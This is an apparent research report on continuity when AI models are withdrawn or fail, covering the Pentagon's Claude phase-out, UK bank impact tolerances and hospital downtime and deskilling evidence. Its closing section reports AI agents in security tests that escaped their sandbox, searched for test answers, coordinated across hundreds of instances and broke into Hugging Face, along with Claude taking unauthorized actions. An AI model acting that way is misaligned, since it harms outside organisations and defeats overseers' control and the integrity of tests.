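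On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) carried the story in Spanish). The report came 220 days after the ban, 39 days after Hegseth's original deadline and six days after the revised one. The military may have met the revised deadline, since the last use could have been some days before the report. 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026), a South Korean article based on the BBC's reporting, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

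It is harder to establish whether the substitutes are as good as Claude. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either, but he was defending the decision to remove Claude and gave no measurements. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official was comparing Claude with GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform where the official could not build agents or connect the AI to an inbox. Much of the difference may come from those restrictions, which would have slowed Claude too.

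### How much notice a removal needs

A phase-out protects an activity only if it lasts long enough. Let R be the replacement time and N the notice, during which the old model keeps running. If R is longer than N, the activity has no adequate model for R − N days. That gap should not exceed the activity's recovery time objective (RTO), so

N ≥ R − RTO

Suppose an intelligence team needs 120 days to replace a model and can sort reports by hand for ten days before the backlog becomes unmanageable. The team would then need at least 110 days' notice. Customers who lost Fable 5 in June had almost no notice, so they avoided an unacceptable gap only if they could move to another model within their RTO.

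The notice that matters is the one that reaches the people doing the work. The Air Force did not issue its own order until 21 May, and the research laboratory sent its contractors formal notice on 9 July. The contractors had until 1 August to report their use of Anthropic's products and until 1 September to remove them. The laboratory kept the remaining weeks for paperwork and contract changes.

| Part of the 180 days from 2 April | Days |
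|---|---|
| Before the laboratory's formal notice | 98 |
| For contractors to find, report and remove the products | 54 |
| Reserved for administration | 28 |

A contractor that waited for formal instructions had less than a third of the official 180 days to replace Claude, although some contractors had heard earlier and all could have read about the ban in February. If replacement took 80 days, the contractor that waited faced a 26-day gap.

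Longer notice also prolongs whatever risk justified the removal. Anthropic argued in court that the government contradicted itself by calling Claude a security risk while requiring the company to supply it for up to six months. The two positions can be consistent, since a customer may tolerate a supplier for six months but not for ten years. They would be much harder to reconcile if the department had believed that Claude might sabotage an operation at any moment. A phase-out therefore suits a model that an organisation no longer wants to depend on, but if a model is causing serious harm, the organisation needs to stop using it immediately, even if no substitute is ready.

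The phase-out also required Anthropic's cooperation. The department relied on the company for regular updates to Claude, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help move the military to another supplier. A provider that went bankrupt or was under a government order might be unable to supply updates or help with the move, and the planned notice would then be of little use.

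Michael said the Pentagon's reliance on a single model was a mistake regardless of the dispute. Approving and connecting a second model in advance removes the slowest stages of replacement. If those stages take 90 of the intelligence team's 120 days, the team could replace its model in 30 days and would need only 20 days' notice. That estimate assumes regular tests of the second model and practice for the staff.

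## How banks set limits on disruption to services that use AI

British banks must set a separate limit on disruption for each important service, unlike the Pentagon, which set one deadline for removing Claude from every military system, whatever the system did. The banks then arrange their staff and technology, including any AI, to stay within each limit. Finance has the most developed rules for ranking services in this way, and in July 2026 a researcher at the University of Oxford proposed a method for applying them to AI.

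### Setting an impact tolerance

Two regulators oversee banks and insurers in the UK. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England, supervises their financial soundness, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) protects customers and markets.

A firm begins by listing its important business services. A service is important if it has identifiable users outside the firm and disrupting it could threaten the firm itself, an insurer's policyholders or the UK's financial stability. An internal activity such as payroll does not qualify on its own, but it matters if an important service cannot run without it. In the PRA's example, a risk-management team has to approve trades before they go through, so the approval process is part of the trading service. If an AI model approved the trades, the firm would have to make the model resilient too.

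The firm then sets an impact tolerance for each service. To set it, managers can assume an outage of a certain length, judge the consequences, and try longer outages until the risk becomes unacceptable. If five days without a service would endanger financial stability, the tolerance has to be less than five days. It has to hold even at peak times.

Every tolerance includes a length of time, but firms can add other measures, such as the number of interrupted transactions or a minimum share of normal capacity. The FCA requires firms to set a separate tolerance at the point where harm to customers becomes intolerable. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Indicators of Harm* (2025), which draws on FCA policy, describes two levels less severe than intolerable harm. Inconvenience is brief and costs customers nothing, while harm includes financial losses that the firm can still put right.

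Managers use the tolerance to set a recovery time objective (RTO) and a recovery point objective (RPO) for the systems behind the service, so it serves the same purpose as the maximum tolerable downtime (MTD) in a business impact analysis (BIA). The PRA says firms should ignore the cause and probability of a disruption when they set the tolerance. A bank would therefore have the same tolerance for a provider's crash as for a government order like the one that removed Claude Fable 5 for 18 days. The cause matters later, when the bank tests whether it could stay within the tolerance in "severe but plausible" scenarios, which since June 2026 have included the sudden loss of a model by government order.

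The PRA also accepts that continuing a service can do more damage than suspending it, for instance when a firm cannot be sure the service's data is reliable. Firms may decide not to resume a service within the time they set, and the PRA does not want them to act inappropriately just to meet a tolerance. A bank can therefore keep a service suspended after its RTO has expired, but it still has to decide for itself what condition must be met before restarting.

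A tolerance applies to one disruption at a time. The Claude outage of 3 September 2026 lasted less than three hours, so a bank with a 24-hour tolerance would stay well within it even if a similar outage happened every week.

### Oversight of suppliers

A bank has to stay within its tolerances even when it relies on suppliers. The EU has a similar regime, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Shelby (2026) explains in *The AI Resilience Gap* that an AI system supporting a financial service counts as information and communication technology under DORA. The firm has to manage the system's risks, test its resilience, report incidents and oversee whoever supplies it.

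European supervisors can also oversee a supplier directly if they designate it as critical. According to an article on the legal news site Mondaq, they assessed each supplier's importance to the financial system, its role in critical functions and how easily customers could replace its services. The 19 companies on their first list, published in November 2025, were mostly in cloud computing, telecoms, data and business software, and did not include OpenAI or Anthropic.

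In the UK, the Treasury designates critical third parties, which are suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as the first four, with designations effective from 13 July 2026. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November. None of the nine is a specialist AI developer like OpenAI or Anthropic.

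Regulators can require designated suppliers to test scenarios, assess themselves and report incidents in stages, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. Some AI may come under this oversight indirectly, since Google develops Gemini and the large clouds resell other companies' models. However, the oversight covers only the systemic services each supplier provides to finance, so designating Google Cloud does not necessarily bring Gemini under supervision.

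In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee called on the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. After the July announcement, the committee said the government might need to consider specific AI firms as finance came to use more AI, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026). Rachel Blake, the minister responsible, told the committee that she expected to designate only a small number of suppliers, according to a summary of her letter in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026).

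The best argument for designating an AI company as a critical third party is that a regulator can find out how many banks depend on the same model, which no bank can see for itself. But designation would not give any bank a fallback. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) says that firms remain responsible for their own contingency plans.

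### What the Bank of England and the FCA said in 2026

On 1 April, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, rejected the Treasury Committee's accusation that the authorities were waiting to see what AI would do (Breeden, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026). Later that month she described tests of whether AI systems might all sell at once and deepen a market fall, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). By October the Bank was considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector, according to the title of Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

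In May the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury jointly warned that frontier models could already outperform skilled human hackers. They told firms to improve their oversight of suppliers and their ability to recover, but introduced no new rules. The FCA has repeatedly said it does not intend to write rules specifically for AI. In October it published examples of good and poor practice instead (FCA, *AI in financial services*, 2026).

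*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), conducted for the FCA, supported this approach. It judged the overall framework sound and found that firms mainly wanted clarity about how to apply it. Mills was more worried about many firms relying on the same models, because a change or failure in one could spread quickly. Mills also reported that nearly everyone consulted thought AI could no longer be switched off. That may be true of the technology as a whole, but the US government had caused the shutdown of two models only the month before.

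On 26 October the two regulators published their fourth survey of the industry, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026). The figures below come from *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (DIGIT, 2026) and *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026).

| Measure | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
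| AI systems from outside suppliers | 33% | 39% |
| AI systems that firms rate as highly material | 16% | 7% |
| Highly material AI systems from outside suppliers | 35% | 53% |

The regulators cautioned that the two surveys covered different firms and had different scopes, but more than half of these firms' most important AI systems now come from suppliers. Only 24% of respondents had deep knowledge of suppliers' AI, compared with 77% for AI they had built themselves. 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and contracts.

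Few firms let AI act freely on services protected by an impact tolerance. Of the 105 firms that answered detailed questions, 80% had deployed agents but only 2% had given any broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for tasks such as starting payments or executing trades. This limited use weakens the case for designating an AI company immediately. But 63% of respondents expect dependence on critical suppliers to be a high or severe concern within three years, compared with 40% who consider it one now.

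### Shelby's framework

Shelby argues that banks manage AI under two sets of rules without connecting them. The EU's AI Act and similar standards cover whether a system is safe, fair and properly supervised, while resilience rules cover whether a service continues when a system fails. A bank can be left unable to lend if a provider withdraws its lending model, even if the model is accurate and well documented. Shelby thinks banks often miss this risk because separate departments handle the two sets of rules and rarely share a list of systems, but gives no figures for how common the problem is.

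The proposed remedy uses the services and tolerances that banks have already defined. For each important service, the bank would list every AI component the service relies on, including those inside purchased products, which are easy to miss.

The bank then judges each component's criticality, meaning how badly its failure would affect the service, and its substitutability. Shelby uses three classes:

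- **Substitutable:** the bank could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort and in acceptable time.
- **Degradable:** the service could continue within its impact tolerance in a reduced form or without AI, for instance with staff or fixed rules.
- **Irreducible:** there is no workable fallback, so the service stops when the AI does.

Criticality and substitutability together determine the tier.

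| Tier | Criticality | Class | What the bank should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Inform the board, seek assurance from the provider, plan an exit and work to make the AI replaceable |
| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Set a tolerance for running without the AI and rehearse the fallback |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Contain the AI and make sure critical services do not start to depend on it |
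| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Apply ordinary monitoring and control of changes |

Shelby's table of tiers omits degradable, low-criticality components, which presumably belong in Tier 4. The tiers show where a bank should spend money on resilience before an incident, but they do not set the order of recovery during one. For example, a Tier 1 component may support a service that can wait two days, while a Tier 2 component supports one that can wait only an hour.

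Much of the framework depends on whether the fallback would work in practice. Shelby writes that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control." If a plan relies on people taking over, the bank needs enough staff who still know how to do the work and who practise it. Otherwise the component is irreducible, even if the bank's records list a fallback for it.

The last step is to add up everything that depends on each provider. Several uses that look minor separately may together make the provider critical. Shelby recommends placing a layer of software between the bank's programs and the models, so that engineers can change providers without rewriting every program.

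### Three examples from the paper

Shelby's first example is an assistant that answers customers' routine questions. Its criticality is high because customers use it constantly, but it is degradable because the bank's contact centre has enough staff to take over, so it belongs in Tier 2.

If the assistant works well, managers may be tempted to cut the contact centre's capacity. Suppose the bank receives 10,000 questions a day and its staff could answer 11,000 working at their limit. Staff could then replace the assistant for as long as they could keep up that pace. If managers cut capacity to 8,000, the backlog of unanswered questions will grow by 2,000 a day whenever the assistant is down. The assistant may then belong in Tier 1, even though nobody has changed the AI or its entry in the register.

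A model that monitors payments for suspicious activity is a harder case. The bank replaced its fixed rules with the model and scrapped the old software, so it has no other way to check payments. This makes the model irreducible and puts it in Tier 1. If the model fails, the bank has to stop payments or let them through unchecked. The bank therefore has a strong reason to leave the model running while it investigates a suspected fault.

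Keeping the old rules would make the model degradable, because the bank could fall back on them if the model failed. The bank would have to update the rules as criminals changed their methods, and test them on current payments. The rules would probably catch less than the model does, so the bank would also need to decide how long it could accept weaker checks. Shelby argues that a bank should deliberately decide whether to keep the rules before it scraps the old software.

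In the remaining example, one frontier AI provider supports the customer assistant, several internal tools and the software that reads new customers' documents. If the provider failed, the bank would lose all of these at once, even if none is critical on its own. The PRA already expects firms setting tolerances to consider related services that share resources, and fallbacks share resources too. Suppose the bank needs 60 extra staff to replace the assistant, 25 to read documents by hand and 15 to replace the internal tools. With 70 people to spare, it could cover any one of these losses, but it would need 100 if the provider failed.

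Shelby would treat such a provider as a candidate critical third party. The bank can manage it as one of its most important suppliers, but only the Treasury can designate it as critical. The Treasury would also consider the whole financial system, and a provider that is vital to one bank may be unimportant to that system.

### Setting a limit on wrong answers

A tolerance of four hours' downtime does not protect against silent degradation, because the service never goes down. Shelby gives the example of a bank's lending model that is gradually applied to a new group of customers. The model scores every application on time, but its scores become less accurate because the new applicants differ from those in its training data. The bank records perfect availability while it refuses good borrowers or lends to people who cannot repay.

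Shelby therefore proposes that tolerances cover correctness as well as time. The PRA's definition already leaves room for this, since firms can add other measures to the time limit. A bank could set a maximum number of extra wrong decisions from a single fault. If the model makes r decisions an hour and a fault raises its error rate from e₀ to e₁, it reaches a limit of B extra wrong decisions after

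T = B / (r(e₁ − e₀))

Suppose a model screens 3,000 payments an hour and normally gets 2% wrong, and the bank sets B, the limit on extra mistakes, at 500. If a fault raises the error rate to 8%, the model makes 180 extra mistakes an hour and reaches the limit in about 2.8 hours.

To notice the fault in time, the bank needs test cases with known answers, so every hour it mixes 200 invented payments, which move no money, into the real ones. If the model gets 12 or more of them wrong, a program automatically switches to the fallback. A healthy model gets about four wrong and would trigger a false alarm by chance about once every seven or eight weeks. A model with the fault gets 16 wrong on average, and each hourly check has an 88% chance of detecting the fault.

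If switching takes 15 minutes and the fault begins just after a check, these are the results:

| Check that detects the fault | Time until the fallback takes over | Extra wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 hour | 1 h 15 min | 225 |
| After 2 hours | 2 h 15 min | 405 |
| After 3 hours | 3 h 15 min | 585 |

The bank exceeds its limit only if the first two checks both miss the fault, and the probability of that is about 1.4%. If it checked once a day instead, it could make more than 4,000 extra mistakes before the fallback took over.

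Smaller faults are harder to catch. If the error rate rises only to 4%, the model takes more than eight hours to reach the limit, but each check has an 11% chance of detecting the fault, so the bank would exceed its limit about 40% of the time. The bank could also count mistakes over the previous eight hours, when a healthy model would get about 32 of 1,600 test payments wrong and the faulty one about 64. With a second threshold of 50 mistakes, it would catch the fault just in time in about 97% of cases.

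The same arithmetic applies to the decision to switch back. A model with a 4% error rate passes a single hourly check 89% of the time, so one pass is weak evidence that engineers have fixed it. A sensible condition for restarting would require many more test questions.

Test questions also have to resemble the current work. In Shelby's lending example, the model would keep scoring well on a test set based on the bank's old customers, because it still judges those customers well. The bank would have to monitor how its applicants were changing and add new cases to the set. It may wait months for the right answers, since it has to see who repays.

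An automatic switch is useful only if the bank has a substitute for the model. In the payment example, the bank has scrapped its old rules, so staff could respond to an alarm as they would to an outage, by stopping payments or leaving them unchecked. They could also keep using the faulty model. If it still caught most suspicious payments, this might be the least harmful option until they had a substitute.

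### Weaknesses of the framework

The tiers are qualitative, as Shelby acknowledges, so two managers could disagree about whether a component is critical or how much effort is "acceptable" when replacing it. Shelby suggests a numerical score for substitutability, based on the time and effort a replacement would take. The replacement time from the Pentagon case could be one input. A component would count as substitutable if the bank could replace it within the service's impact tolerance. It would count as degradable if the fallback could start within that tolerance and last until a replacement was ready. A contact centre that can work at full capacity for two weeks would not be a sufficient fallback if a new model took three months to approve.

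No one has shown that the framework works in practice. Shelby's examples are invented, and the paper does not report a trial at a bank. A fair trial could have several teams classify the same components independently to see whether they agree, then switch off some of those components to check whether the fallbacks work. Until someone runs such a trial, the framework is best used as a list of things to investigate. Its advice to rehearse fallbacks is sound even if the tiers are unreliable, because a rehearsal tests the fallback directly.

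An outside provider may also change its model without notice, and the bank cannot inspect the model to find out why its answers have become worse. Many firms may not be ready for the monitoring Shelby proposes, since only about half of those in the survey reported ongoing monitoring of their AI. A bank can still send test questions to a model it reaches through a programming interface (API) and compare the answers without knowing how the model works. Testing is much harder when the AI is part of a purchased product that accepts only real customer records. The bank may then have to negotiate for a way to run tests and for advance notice of changes to the model.

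## Whether hospitals can work without their AI tools

Shelby's framework accepts trained staff as a fallback for a bank's AI. Hospitals are a good place to test whether people can take over, because they have lost their computer systems many times and researchers have measured what happened to patients. Researchers have also measured how well doctors work without an AI tool once they are used to it.

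### What US law requires hospitals to plan

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the US law on health data, requires hospitals to have a contingency plan for fires, system failures and other emergencies that damage systems containing electronic patient information. eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information* lists the plan's five parts.

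| Part of the plan | What the hospital has to do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Data backup | Keep exact copies that it can retrieve | Required |
| Disaster recovery | Restore lost data | Required |
| Emergency mode operation | Continue the critical processes that keep patient data secure | Required |
| Testing and revision | Test the plan periodically and correct it | Addressable |
| Criticality analysis | Assess how important each application and set of data is | Addressable |

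A hospital still has to adopt an "addressable" measure if it is reasonable and appropriate. Otherwise, the hospital has to record why it is not, and adopt an equivalent measure if one is reasonable.

The criticality analysis is the closest thing in HIPAA to a business impact analysis (BIA), although it starts from applications and data instead of activities. Emergency mode operation concerns the security of data, not the care of patients, so a hospital could comply with this part of the rule and still have no plan for reading scans without AI. Withdrawing a model, as happened with Claude Fable 5, might not count as an emergency under the rule, because it doesn't damage the hospital's own systems.

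These analyses can also become outdated. Oklahoma State University's *Applications and Data Criticality Analysis* (2005), a one-page policy for its health services, lists network services first among its critical items, as the dependency rule would suggest. Its latest revision is dated July 2013, long before hospitals used generative AI.

In December 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed stricter rules that would require hospitals to write procedures for restoring certain systems and data within 72 hours, using a criticality analysis to decide the order (*HIPAA Security Rule Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Strengthen Cybersecurity*). This would amount to a legal recovery time objective (RTO), though three days is far too long for some systems and unnecessarily short for others. The current rule remains in force, and the government now expects to take final action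 in July 2027, 14 months later than planned (Higgins and Hafkey, 2026, *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*).

### What happened when hospital computers failed

The worst failures involve ransomware, which criminals use to lock an organisation's computers and demand payment. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) links attacks on US hospitals to claims data from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Its abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), reports that hospital volume fell by 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, in-hospital deaths rose by 34–38%.

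A hospital can send new patients elsewhere more easily than it can move the people on its wards, but this adds work for neighbouring hospitals. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) covers two emergency departments near a health system that was under attack for a month. The two departments received more ambulances, waits grew longer, and more patients left without being seen.

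Less severe failures have caused delays and mistakes. Scantlebury, Sheard and colleagues (2021, *What are the implications for patient safety and experience*) interviewed 16 staff after an English hospital lost its pathology system for three weeks. The hospital recorded no harm to patients, but staff disagreed about how close it had come to a major incident. They had relied mostly on informal workarounds, even though formal guidance existed. Mehta, Sloss and colleagues (2019, *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine*) checked the drug charts of 47 patients in a London critical-care unit that had switched to paper and found 26 medication errors and one unrecorded allergy. The review *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use* cites a study in which surgical patients spent 10% longer in the operating room when the records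 system was down.

A hospital that loses only an AI tool still has its records, so the ransomware figures probably overstate the harm. They are more useful for showing which patients cannot wait. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies and identified two groups at particular risk: people whose outcomes depend on treatment within minutes or hours, such as those with a stroke or a major injury, and people who depend on digital systems for regular treatment and can deteriorate quickly, such as those with cancer or diabetes.

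Some cancer doctors had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory. At one cancer service, infusion visits initially fell by 63%, and staff rationed chemotherapy, giving priority to patients with organs in danger or worsening pain. They had to rank patients within a single activity, which an ordinary business impact analysis (BIA) does not do.

### Delayed paperwork and delayed treatment

Only some of a hospital's software affects treatment directly. On 19 July 2024, a faulty security update caused computers to fail around the world. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) measured disruption at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals that day in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*. They linked 21.8% of the nearly 1,100 internet-based services they examined to direct patient care.

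AI tools vary just as much. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) reports an American Medical Association survey in which 81% of physicians used AI. Hospitals use it for billing and as a scribe that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes a fictional nurse, a composite of real nurses' experiences, who deals with at least eight kinds of AI in one shift, including software that summarises patients' charts, drafts orders and helps to discharge patients.

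The next table classifies some common uses. The last column is a judgement about an ordinary hospital, since nobody appears to have measured these effects.

| Use of AI | Fallback | What a pause delays |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | Staff hold the claims until later | Payment to the hospital |
| Drafting notes | Doctors write their own | Paperwork at first, then appointments |
| Scheduling nurses | Managers draw up the rota | Nothing until the next rota is due |
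| Discharging patients | Nurses give the instructions | The patient's departure and the next patient's bed |
| Summarising charts and drafting orders | Doctors read the full record and write the orders | Tests and medicines |
| Reading scans or sorting emergency patients | Radiologists and nurses do it | Diagnosis and treatment |

During a long outage, losing an AI tool that handles paperwork can also delay care. Suppose a doctor normally sees 20 patients in 400 minutes, and writing notes without an AI scribe adds five minutes to each appointment. The doctor can then see only 16 patients in the same time, and the other four have to wait.

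The boundary between paperwork and clinical work also moves as the products change. In *Beyond AI Scribes* (2026), Akula, a data architect at the health system Midland Health, argues that scribes are turning into agents that act in clinical work. A hospital that classified its scribe as paperwork would have to reconsider once the scribe began placing orders.

A fallback can fail even when staff have the necessary skills. In Wells and Park's account, a nurse spends a week looking for someone with authority to override the scheduling system and finds nobody. Managers who want staff to take over from an AI have to give them the access and authority to do so.

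Hospitals can do without some AI tools permanently. *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026) reports that health systems are dropping products because patients ignored them or because Epic, the records company, had made them redundant. These include a virtual navigator at Baptist Health and cameras at Renown that used AI to detect falls.

Few outages of frontier models in hospitals have been documented, and no published study appears to have measured their effect on patients. This may be partly because hospitals had few places to report them. The patient-safety organisation ECRI opened its reporting network to AI errors only in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026) describes this as an attempt to fill a gap in the data. The shortage of reports is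 therefore weak evidence that the tools are reliable.

### Whether doctors lose skills when they use AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The AI used was a specialised program that marks suspicious spots on the screen, not a frontier model, so the results may not apply to tools that write notes or suggest diagnoses.

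*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish centres. After the centres introduced the AI in late 2021, it switched on or off automatically according to the date. The study compared examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after.

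| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without the AI, adenoma detection fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the drop. If the AI caused it, doctors who had become used to the tool would miss adenomas in about six more patients per hundred during an outage. This would be silent degradation in the human fallback, because the examinations would still take place on time.

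But the doctors also found fewer adenomas with the AI on than they had before the centres introduced it, although that difference could be due to chance. Something else may therefore have lowered detection whether the AI was on or off. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the extra workload might explain the fall in detection. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

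A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used a similar AI, while they used it and after it was removed, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm wide.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
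|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results after removal differed significantly from its results before. But some of the less experienced doctors performed few examinations in the last stage, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade after the AI is gone. An outage is more like the Polish case, because it begins while people are used to relying on the tool. The experienced Norwegian doctors' examinations in the last stage took place on average about four months after those with AI, so a dip lasting only a few days might not show in the average.

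Other studies have also had mixed results. Pedersen and colleagues cite work by Okumura and others in which detection without AI did not decline over three years. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees taught with AI later did better when working independently, but the study included only six doctors. Budzyń and colleagues, however, cite an experiment in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected help from AI.

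There is no direct evidence on whether using language models erodes clinicians' skills. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, looked for evidence that clinicians perform worse without AI after using it and found direct evidence only in the Polish study. Hospitals therefore don't know whether doctors who rely on a frontier model will keep their skills.

### How the limit shrinks as reliance grows

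Staff may also be less able to take over from the AI because managers have cut their numbers, as in the bank contact centre example, or because new employees have never done the work without it. This can greatly shorten the maximum tolerable downtime (MTD).

Consider an invented hospital where ten scans an hour need reading and managers regard a backlog of 120 as unacceptable. If staff alone can read h scans an hour, then

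MTD = 120 / (10 − h)

| Scans staff read per hour | Growth of the backlog per hour | MTD |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 60 hours |
| 6 | 4 | 30 hours |
| 4 | 6 | 20 hours |

When the hospital buys the AI, its staff can read eight scans an hour without it, so the hospital can manage an outage of up to 60 hours. A few years later, they can read only four an hour, and the hospital can manage for only 20 hours. A supplier's promise to restore the service within 48 hours, which was adequate at first, now allows an outage more than twice as long as the hospital can manage.

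Patients' waiting times deteriorate even faster. With 120 scans in the queue, the last patient waits 15 hours if staff read eight an hour and 30 hours if they read four. If managers set the limit at a 15-hour wait instead, the formula becomes

MTD = 15h / (10 − h)

and the limit falls from 60 hours to ten.

Staff can protect the most urgent patients by reading their scans first. If three of the ten scans each hour are urgent, even the slower team can keep up with those. But if the AI was identifying the urgent scans, staff have to take over that job too.

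Reliance can also grow without any loss of skill. The AI may allow the hospital to accept 12 scans an hour instead of 10. If staff can still read only 8 an hour without it, they would reach the backlog limit in 30 hours, half the original time. The hospital therefore has to remeasure its tolerable downtime when the workload, the staff or the AI's share of the work changes, even if nothing has gone wrong.

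### What it costs to rehearse without AI

Measuring how fast staff work without AI is better than estimating it, because a small error in the pace can greatly change the maximum tolerable downtime (MTD). If managers estimate eight scans an hour but the true pace could be from seven to nine, the MTD could be from 40 to 120 hours. Timing staff during a rehearsal without AI would narrow that range.

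*Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a planned 90-minute shutdown at a hospital with 1,936 inpatients. It began at 2 a.m., and departments had time to prepare. Staff issued 22 prescriptions through an emergency system, and each took almost 19 minutes on average to complete. The emergency system worked, but a test on a quiet night is little evidence of how it would perform on a busy weekday morning.

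A four-hour rehearsal without the AI at the invented hospital would leave a backlog of eight scans if staff read eight an hour, or 24 if they read four. If the department can read 14 an hour once the AI is back on, it would clear the backlog in two hours in the first case and six in the second. These results are probably optimistic for a 60-hour outage, because a short exercise cannot show how tired staff would become.

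The Polish centres' automatic schedule could be a model for more regular practice without AI, but the practice may harm some patients. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors found a polyp in 7.6 more patients per hundred with AI than before they had it. The experienced doctors showed no measurable benefit, so their working without AI would probably do patients little harm. But a hospital that rehearsed only with experienced doctors would not learn how newer colleagues would cope without AI when working alone on a night shift.

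Budzyń and colleagues considered it ethical to switch the AI off because colonoscopy with and without it was routine care. That argument will be harder to make where AI becomes the standard. A hospital could instead have staff record their own reading of each scan before they see the AI's. Patients would still benefit from the AI, and managers could measure how fast staff worked and what they missed, but the work would take longer.

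If a rehearsal shows that the staff's pace has fallen to four scans an hour, the invented hospital can arrange a faster recovery or rebuild their capacity. To return to the original 60-hour limit, it would need enough people to read another four scans an hour, or about 35,000 more a year with round-the-clock staffing.

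## Pausing AI agents after the break-ins of summer 2026

Hospitals plan mainly for the harm that follows when an AI tool stops, but in the summer of 2026 AI agents did harm while running, when they broke into other organisations' computers during security tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies then suspended part of their work. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was holding back its next major model. On 1 September, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused some training and testing.

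A business impact analysis (BIA) sets a target for how soon a stopped system should run again. When an agent is attacking somebody, the more urgent questions are how soon people can stop it and what they have to check before restarting it.

### What the agents did and who noticed

AI companies test how well their models can hack so that they know which safeguards a release needs. The tests run in sandboxes, which are isolated computers, on models that lack many of the safeguards in the customer versions.

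In July, agents in one of OpenAI's tests reached the internet and searched for the test's answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an experimental model kept for internal research did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, but Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

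The agents first extracted internal data from Hugging Face's servers on Saturday 11 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it without knowing who was behind it, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI linked the break-in to the agents on 20 July, nine days after it happened. Its staff were investigating a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own network when they found Hugging Face's credentials among files the agents had stored.

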